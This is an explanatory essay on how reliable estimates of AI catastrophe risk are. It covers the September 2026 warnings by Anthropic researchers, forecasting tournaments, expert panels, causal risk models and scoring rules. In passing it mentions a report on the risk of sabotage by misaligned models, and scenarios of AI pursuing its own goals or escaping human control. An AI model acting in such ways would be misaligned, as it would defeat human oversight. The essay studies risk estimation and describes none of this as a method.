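# How far to trust estimates of AI catastrophe risk when those who estimate are not those who decide

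## Who estimates the risk, who decides, and what makes an estimate reliable

An estimate of AI catastrophe risk is a judgment of how likely AI is to cause harm on a very large scale by some date. A catastrophe is an event of a stated size, such as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Human extinction is a narrower event and needs a separate estimate. Most estimators, the people and organizations that produce these estimates, work at AI companies, on forecasting panels or at universities. The deciders, who choose whether to act on an estimate, are company executives, regulators, legislators and voters. They can rarely check the estimates they receive.

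### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes him alongside replies from two current Anthropic employees. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), said Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that AI developers believe their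 technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees were generally more worried.

None of this was a company estimate. Financial Express pointed out that Hubinger had described the figure as his own view and that Anthropic had assigned no official probability to extinction. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks also wrote in a personal capacity. Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", which Manx Radio included but many retellings left out. He was worried about AI that uses its own abilities to build a smarter successor. Coxon's most famous sentence is a report of what other people believe could happen and contains no probability.

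The post passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, thought most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), but they wanted different things. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu was pushing a bill to make developers build in a "kill switch". Representative Nathaniel Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said that AI needed to flourish.

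President Trump, however, said he had no concerns about AI leading to extinction and worried instead about losing the race with China, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, called the alarm a "doom loop".

Hubinger's post gave a number and a one-line reason but no working that an outsider could follow, so politicians looked for something else to go on. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* recounted that Senator Ted Cruz remembered Elon Musk once telling him the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10–20%, a figure that cannot be checked either. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks also shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with advocacy groups; Coxon said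 the decision was his own. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender "I think he's wrong", arguing that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker favoured a special committee on AI because it could do the learning "for me". In Britain, on the Wednesday, a day after Coxon resigned, the former minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter to the prime minister calling for a new treaty.

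### Who knows, who decides and who bears the risk

Knowledge, motive and power over AI development sit with different people. The table simplifies, since no group is of one mind.

| Party | What it knows | What it wants | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | Unreleased models, test results, internal incidents | Safe systems, scientific success, pay that often includes shares | Their own labour and what they say in public |
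| Company executives | The same, plus budgets and release plans | Revenue, a place at the frontier and, by their own account, safety | Training, release and spending on safety |
| Forecasting panels | Public evidence and the record of comparable events | Accuracy and a name for it | Nothing directly |
| Government institutes | Results on the models they get to test | Early warning for ministers | Their own findings |
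| Regulators | What companies disclose, by law or by choice | Compliance, and no disaster on their watch | The powers that legislators have given them |
| Legislators | Briefings, hearings, the press | Re-election, national advantage, public safety | Law and public money |
| The public | Mostly news reports | Safety, work, useful products | Votes and purchases |

Government institutes that could inform decision-makers about AI risk depend largely on the companies' consent for access to models. Manx Radio cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. The institute's American counterpart also tests what companies volunteer. JB Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen said in Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* that the only American protections were "completely voluntary" and that no agency could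 investigate serious AI incidents. That is somewhat too strong, since national security concerns had delayed recent releases by both companies, according to an AFP story in Gulf News. Still, a government can hold up a release without learning how dangerous the model is.

Company researchers know the models best, but they know much less about everything else that an extinction would involve. Talking Points Memo, agreeing with the AI critic Gary Marcus, complained that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they expect it to begin. The complaint has merit, because a misbehaving model would have to cause billions of deaths through pathogens, power grids or weapons, and knowing how the model behaves explains only the first part of that process.

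Executives are the only group in the table with both inside knowledge and control, so a company both estimates the risk and decides what to do about it. In August 2026 Anthropic assessed the risks of an unreleased model, "Model 2", and said in the same report that it had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The decision was cautious, but the same firm judged the danger and chose the response. Its prospectus for investors says that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The prospectus also says that new models increase customer usage, and so revenue, Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported.

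If an AI company causes a catastrophe, any harm beyond its assets and insurance falls on people who neither estimated the risk nor made the decision, most of whom live in other countries. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a passage in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry together might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

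### What a figure such as "more than 10%" means

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has put the risk at 10–20% and has also said that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

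They are right if a probability has to be a frequency. An insurer who puts the chance of a house fire at 0.3% a year has counted fires. Nobody can count civilisations that built superintelligence. But a probability can also express a degree of belief, and Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s showed how to give such a belief a number. Imagine an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red. Ask the estimator which is more likely, a red ball on one blind draw or human extinction from AI within ten years. Then change the number of red balls until he cannot choose between the two. The share of red balls is his probability. (For ordinary events a bet would serve as well, but nobody collects on extinction.)

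Degrees of belief have to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance of happening and an 80% chance of not happening would think it fair to pay 30p for a ticket worth £1 if it happens and 80p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. Buying both would lose them 10p either way. Similarly, anyone who puts extinction within five years at 10% must put the death of more than 10% of people in that time at 10% or higher, because extinction would include it. But consistency does not determine whether the chance of extinction should be 10% or 0.001%, so a person's estimates can be consistent and still badly wrong.

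A decider who declines to give a number still faces the difficulty. A president who has no concerns about extinction also holds a very low degree of belief in it, and that belief is based on no more counted cases than Hubinger's.

A single percentage also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose two rockets each have an estimated 10% chance of failing, but one has failed 100 times in 1,000 launches and the other once in 10. If each fails on its next launch, the first rocket's failure rate stays at about 10%, while the second's rises to about 18%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, whereas the public hears it as it would hear 10% from an aircraft maker's head of safety. The public therefore misses how far and how fast the estimate might change.

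A risk estimate needs a defined event, a date and a stated condition before anyone can use it or later judge how good it was. The figures circulating in September 2026 were vague on all three.

Hubinger spoke of AI killing all humans, and Marks added "similarly bad outcomes". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. A legislator therefore cannot tell from the wording whether Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" express the same outlook or quite different ones.

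The time frame also slipped. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which leaves a little over four years. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* said "this decade", though the article itself gave the ten-year version. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also used the shorter period when he called a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year and a little over 4% by the end of 2030, so giving 10% for the shorter period more than doubles the estimate.

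The condition attached to an estimate matters most to someone who has to decide. Suppose that only superintelligence could cause extinction. One researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody builds it within ten years and a 25% chance that it then kills everyone. Another puts the chances at 80% and 12.5%. Both will give the overall risk as 10%, since 0.4 × 0.25 and 0.8 × 0.125 both equal 0.1. But a legislator who asks how likely extinction is if a company builds superintelligence should hear 25% from the first researcher and 12.5% from the second.

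Conditions also explain how Hubinger could call present risk low in the same week. He had been an internal reviewer of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the models then in use would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. That finding concerned particular systems in the summer of 2025, while the "more than 10%" estimate was about whatever companies might build in ten years.

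### Four senses of "reliable"

People who ask whether an estimate is reliable may be asking about any of four properties, and an estimate can have one without the others.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. Discrimination is the ability to tell high risks from low ones, giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

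Suppose that ten out of 100 chemical plants will have a serious accident next year. Forecaster A knows only the industry average and gives every plant a 10% chance. A is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which plants are dangerous. Forecaster B has visited them all, and gives 60% to the ten plants that go on to have accidents and 30% to the other ninety. B has separated the two groups perfectly but is badly calibrated, because B's figures imply 33 accidents and there are only ten. A's forecasts are more useful to an insurer deciding how much money to set aside for the whole industry, while B's are more useful to a regulator with enough inspectors for only ten plants.

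People who make decisions about AI are often in the regulator's position, because they need to know whether this model is more dangerous than the last one, which they can't learn from an industry average. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If every new model gets top marks on a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them, however accurate it once was.

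The third property is agreement between repeated or independent estimates. An estimator who says 10% in March and 40% in April, having learned nothing in between, is unreliable in this way, and so is a group whose members study the same evidence and reach very different estimates. The September figures are close but not independent. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said at least 10% in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). But these people read one another's work and heard one another's numbers, and Hinton spoke after Hubinger's figure was already famous. If five researchers all take their number from the same essay, a decider has only one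 independent estimate. Estimates from others in the field differ far more. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, which as odds is about 90,000 times Hinton's 10%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Fourth, a reliable estimate is not distorted by the estimator's interests. Estimators with a stake in the result may report a figure they do not believe, or the stake may bias their beliefs so that they sincerely report a wrong one. Critics said that the September warnings served to raise the companies' valuations. Coxon alleged the opposite distortion, that executives softened in public the fears they voiced in private. He told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a good reason to think he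 meant what he wrote, but it has no bearing on whether his estimates are well calibrated, and a company with billions at stake could still have the number right.

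## How panels, surveys and causal models produce a figure

Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" was one man's judgement. Researchers who want an estimate that others can inspect use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts. Some put the whole question to a panel and combine the answers. Others break the harm into steps, ask about each step and calculate the total risk. Either way, they must choose whom to ask, how to word the question and how to combine the replies, and any of these choices can make the result several times higher or lower.

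### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people selected for high past accuracy, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged them into mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments before its members gave their final figures.

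The organisers could not wait until 2100 to see whose forecasts were right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that they instead tried bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. These bonuses give people a reason to learn how others think, but panel members who all made the same mistake would still predict one another very well.

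The median AI expert ended with a 3% estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. The organisers counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, the median was 12% among experts and about 2% among superforecasters. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money on offer.

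Some of the reasons were mundane. Participants who commented on the announcement complained that the debate took place in written comments, and one remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question in the meantime. Another wondered whether strong team loyalties had made people stubborn. The most and least worried forecasters also agreed to a surprising extent about 45 shorter-run indicators, so they had few near-term facts to argue over. They disagreed about what would happen decades later, which nothing in the summer of 2022 could settle. When the short-run questions fell due, neither superforecasters nor experts proved clearly more accurate.

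The medians also don't show how widely the estimates varied. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the AI experts' estimates fell between one in a thousand and near certainty.

A separate survey of the public gave a median of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Its closeness to the experts' figure is weak evidence of agreement, because the public's answers varied greatly with how the question was asked. When the institute asked the public for the chance of extinction from any cause as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison, the median was 1 in 30 million. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less,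 because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament did not test it.

### Estimates for slow and rapid progress

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are now out of date. The institute's current project began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part.

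In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same size of catastrophe as it had in 2022, but requested separate estimates for two scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while with rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table compares the medians from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) with those from the tournament.

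| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, rapid progress multiplies the risk by five. That is useful to a legislator deciding whether to slow AI down, but someone who wants a single figure for 2100 also needs an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. In an early wave the panel came close to supplying one. Experts predicted what share of the panel would look back in 2030 and choose each scenario as the closest to reality. On average they expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% "slow", with the rest choosing something in between. These shares are not the probabilities of the scenarios, just as a pollster who expects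 a candidate to get 23% of the vote does not give him a 23% chance of winning. The institute first published them as probabilities, and corrected the wording after readers rightly objected.

Hubinger's estimate is well above the panel's. The median expert gave only a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, even though that forecast assumed rapid progress, covered a broader event than extinction and spanned more than twice Hubinger's ten years.

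*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes roughly half of the total variance in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and roughly half to the uncertainty that each expert expresses. A minister who consults only one expert will therefore miss about half of the panel's uncertainty, even after accounting for how unsure that expert is.

The ninth wave also covered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters gave the highest median, 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. So superforecasters do not simply expect AI to go well. In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before that happened.

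### What counts as catastrophic

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported far higher figures for a much nearer date. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons before revising their own. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered between September and November 2025; 214 completed all three rounds.

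The researchers divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, the expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. Experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

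On the first assumption, the experts gave an average chance of 21.5% that AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, would cause catastrophic harm. They put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or higher. With precautions, the 21.5% fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%. The researchers deliberately kept the description of those precautions short, so one expert may have pictured a few safety tests and another a strict licensing law.

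Much of the gap between 21.5% by 2030 and the expert panel's 1% probably comes from the definition of "catastrophic". In the Delphi study, it covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues would therefore count a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion but killed nobody as a catastrophe, while the Forecasting Research Institute would count it as the smaller kind of disaster. Saeri and colleagues also reported means, which a minority of very high answers can pull up, while the institute reported medians.

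The money scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. But "severe" losses still stopped at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no category for it.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 24 figures into the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. The result would depend on how much the risks overlap, which the researchers did not ask the experts. If the 18 larger risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they were all different names for the same disaster, it would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Many of the risks do overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone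 make a bioweapon fits at least two of them.

The experts agreed far more about who would be harmed than about how severe the harm could be. They reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median answer rated a group as extremely vulnerable, and these groups were mostly AI users and members of the public. On severity, they differed most over the probability of catastrophic harm, which is the number a decision-maker most needs. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI pursuing its own goals, than about risks people can already count, such as cybercrime. The researchers thought the disagreement over who should be responsible for preventing harm was largely about values, and that more data would not resolve it.

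### Splitting a harm into steps

Unlike a survey answer, a causal risk model shows how an AI system would cause the harm, because its builder has to write down every step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke the catastrophic failure of a nuclear reactor into smaller events and estimated the chance of each.

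For AI misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected harm per year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of its steps. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 ransomware attacks a year, in which they lock a company's files and demand payment. To succeed, they must get into the network (50%), run their software (60%), reach the important files (50%) and lock them (80%). Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps worked. The product is 12%, so 240 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. At $200,000 each, the damage comes to $48 million. If AI raises the chance of getting in from 50% to 75%, the total becomes $72 million. If it also doubles each group's attempts, the total becomes $144 million.

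Attackers may be able to try more than one route and need only one to work. If two routes are independent and have chances a and b of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For two routes with a 30% chance each, that is 51%.

The numbers come from experts through the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of the Delphi method. Each expert studies the question and answers privately. The group then discusses the answers, each expert privately estimates again, and the analysts combine the second set of estimates. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes is meant to curb overconfidence.

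The analysts turn each expert's answers into a range of possible values for each quantity, with some values more likely than others. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a total. It repeats this many times. The analysts can then estimate how likely the damage is to exceed, say, $1 billion from the share of totals above that amount.

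*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to nine kinds of cybercrime, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. The researchers used standard sets of hacking problems to connect the models to what AI can do. Experts estimated, for example, how likely criminals would be to get into a network if their AI could solve problems only up to a given difficulty. The model of ransomware attacks on small firms alone needed 50 such estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted worked only on that model.

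For the other eight risk models, the researchers instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They compared its answers with the humans' on the ransomware model. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. The risk model multiplies these figures together, so the humans' estimate of how much AI increased the total harm was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. The language model also sometimes estimated less harm from a more capable AI than from a weaker one, which makes no sense under the rules it had been given.

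The human experts had lapses too. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

In an earlier check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. That is reassuring for cybercrime, where a reviewer can draw on years of real attacks, but nobody has such experience of an AI escaping human control.

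Seven of the nine models showed that AI with late-2025 abilities increased the expected harm. The other two showed a fall, for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, and their results are a reason for caution about the method. The language model's output raised the possibility that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but it also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, with fewer very large losses, which alone lowers the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. For now, the models can be used to find out which step people disagree about.

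The method's limits are more serious for extreme events. The models assign zero probability to any route to harm that the analysts did not think of. They also mostly ignore links between quantities, although an attack that becomes easier will presumably attract more attackers. The ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so they probably understate the total uncertainty where rare, enormous losses matter most. Murray and colleagues want separate models for such losses. Jackson and colleagues add that nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas general-purpose AI operates in too many settings for anyone to do the same. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is.

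When catastrophe depends on a long chain of uncertain steps, the choice of summary figure also matters. Suppose there are four independent steps, and an expert thinks each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening. Her probability for each step is 50%, so her probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But if analysts simulate the possible overall probabilities and publish the median, they will report 0.8%, which is almost eight times smaller. She should stand by the 6.25%, since that is what her beliefs imply.

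### Combining several people's estimates

The laws of probability determine which figure is right for one person, but not how to combine the figures of people who disagree. Statisticians call combining them "pooling".

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, another puts it at 25%, and a regulator refuses permission to any project with a risk above 5%. The average of the two forecasts is about 12.6%, so the regulator refuses. Many forecasters would instead use the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 3. Multiplying 1/999 by 1/3 gives 1/2,997, and the square root of that is about 1/55. Odds of 1 to 55 are a probability of about 1.8%, so the regulator would give permission based on the same two forecasts.

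There is a good argument for each method. If one of the two forecasters understands the situation and the regulator has no idea which, the chance of catastrophe is halfway between their figures, and the plain average is correct. The geometric mean handles new evidence better. Suppose a laboratory reports a result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If both forecasters update on the result and the regulator then averages their new figures, the answer is 39%. If the regulator averages first and then updates, it is 59%. The order should not affect the answer, and with the geometric mean both orders give about 15%.

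But one forecaster who is very confident that nothing will happen can sharply lower the geometric mean. If the first forecaster says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the pooled risk drops from 1.8% to about 0.06%, while the plain average hardly moves. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the others answer. The plain average has the opposite weakness, because a few alarmed people can keep it high even when most others disagree.

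The choice of average matters even when opinions are closer together. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) pooled three members' estimates of the risk from accidental biological or chemical harm (10%, 2% and 0.8%) and published a geometric mean of 2.6%. The plain average would have been 4.3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute used medians for its headline figures. A few extreme answers have little effect on a median, but a median can also hide the views of a large minority. If 51 members of a panel say 0.1% and 49 say 50%, the median is 0.1%. A decision-maker who saw all 100 answers would not conclude that the panel thought the risk was negligible, so the individual answers should be published with the summary.

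### Who ends up on the panel

No pooling method can include the people who did not answer. Saeri and colleagues could track response rates for two of their four ways of recruiting experts. They invited 826 people in those two ways, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other respondents came through professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

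A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a third of the 826 would have put some risk at 20% and the rest at 2%. The true mean is 8% and the true median 2%. Suppose also that 40% of the worried experts reply but only 10% of the others. The overall response rate is still 20%, but the survey's mean is 14% and its median is 20%. The median is ten times too high, even though medians are usually little affected by extreme answers.

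The 2022 tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long treated AI as one of the most serious threats to humanity. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts willing to spend months debating these risks with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas, and so to the idea of extinction. Nobody has shown that this explains the gap between the two groups' estimates, but it is a reason not to treat the 3% as the view of AI experts in general, particularly as that figure came from only 29 people.

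Recruiting more experts helps only if they make different mistakes. The Delphi study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around its figure of 21.5%. This interval measures how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not whether such experts are right. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n experts is equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 272 experts are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and at 0.5 to about two.

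Nobody knows how strongly forecasters' errors about AI catastrophe are correlated, because the event has not happened and the errors can't be measured. There are reasons to think the correlation is well above zero. In a Delphi study, experts see one another's answers, which can spread a mistake as easily as correct it. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which suggests that their answers reflect a general outlook on danger as well as the evidence about each technology.

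Choosing people from different professions may not help much either. In the first three waves of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on how fast AI would advance. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The professions may agree because the evidence supports one view, or because they get their ideas about AI from the same few sources, and we can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

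## Whether a forecaster's record can vouch for a catastrophe estimate

When experts disagree, or agree for reasons that outsiders can't see, a decision-maker may reasonably ask which of them has been right before. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, so they have to be judged on other questions. Their record on those is useful only if it covers enough questions and if skill at answering them carries over to questions about AI.

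### Two ways to score a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with one of two penalties. Let f be the probability that a forecaster gave an event, and o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Brier score = (f − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(f) if the event happened, −ln(1 − f) if it did not

A forecaster's record is the average penalty over many questions. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a 10% forecast is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic score, the penalties are 2.30 and 0.11.

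Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. If someone believes the chance is p but reports f, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p.

Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when something very unlikely happens. If one forecaster gave the event a 1% chance and another gave it one in a million, their Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 13.8. A forecaster who called the event impossible gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

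We learn little from either score when the unlikely event does not happen. The blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly show whether the 2022 tournament's experts, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, or its superforecasters, who put it at about 0.4%, were right. The experts' median implies a 97% chance of survival and the superforecasters' implies 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1.

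### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerated risk

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no realistic record could expose a forecaster who exaggerates very small risks, an error they call "simply empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor say it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance that F has the better record with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

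Their algebra is correct for the case they consider. G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. When an event's true probability p is below ε, G's expected extra Brier penalty is (ε − p)², which averages ε²/3. Only a fraction ε of the questions concern such events, so F's average advantage over the whole record is ε³/3, or about one three-millionth of a point. For the logarithmic score, it is about ε²/4, or one forty-thousandth.

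F needs enough questions for this advantage to stand out from luck. The effect of luck on an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the number needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage. That gives 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which is where the hundred million and the trillion come from. Narayanan and Kapoor left out the constants, and including them raises the numbers to about two billion and two trillion.

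But they also assumed that F and G answer different questions, so that either might get an easier or luckier set. If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts whenever the true probability is 1% or more. They then get identical penalties, however surprising the outcome, and those questions cancel out. Only the questions about events below 1% are left. On each of these, F gains about ε − p on the logarithmic score if the event does not happen, and G gains ln(ε/p) if it does. F's advantage on such a question averages ε/4, and its variance is also about ε/4. For a 95% chance of leading, F's expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, which takes

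n = 1.645² × (ε/4) ÷ (ε/4)² ≈ 11/ε

questions about events below the floor. With a 1% floor that is about 1,100. If only one question in 100 concerns such an event, F and G must answer about 110,000 in all.

| Forecasts needed from each forecaster | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, 1% floor | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions, 1% floor | 110,000 | 80,000 |
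| Same questions, all about events below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |
| Same questions, floor of 1 in 10,000, all about events below it | 110,000 | 80,000 |

These figures assume that luck follows a normal curve, which is a rough fit because only five or so of the 1,100 events would happen. A closer calculation for the logarithmic score gives F a 93% chance of leading after 1,100 questions, and F would need about 1,400 for a 95% chance. The assumption that the questions are independent matters much more. If the results of any two questions had a correlation of 0.01, 1,100 questions would provide only as much evidence as about 92 independent ones.

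Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. In the thought experiment, G's 1% is on average only twice the true probability. If a forecaster instead gives 1% to 300 independent events that each have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%.

Exaggeration at the 1% level can be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim, if the forecasters answer the same questions and enough of those questions concern unlikely events. Their claim holds in practice for much smaller risks, because nobody is likely to write 100,000 questions about events with a chance below 1 in 10,000 and wait for the answers.

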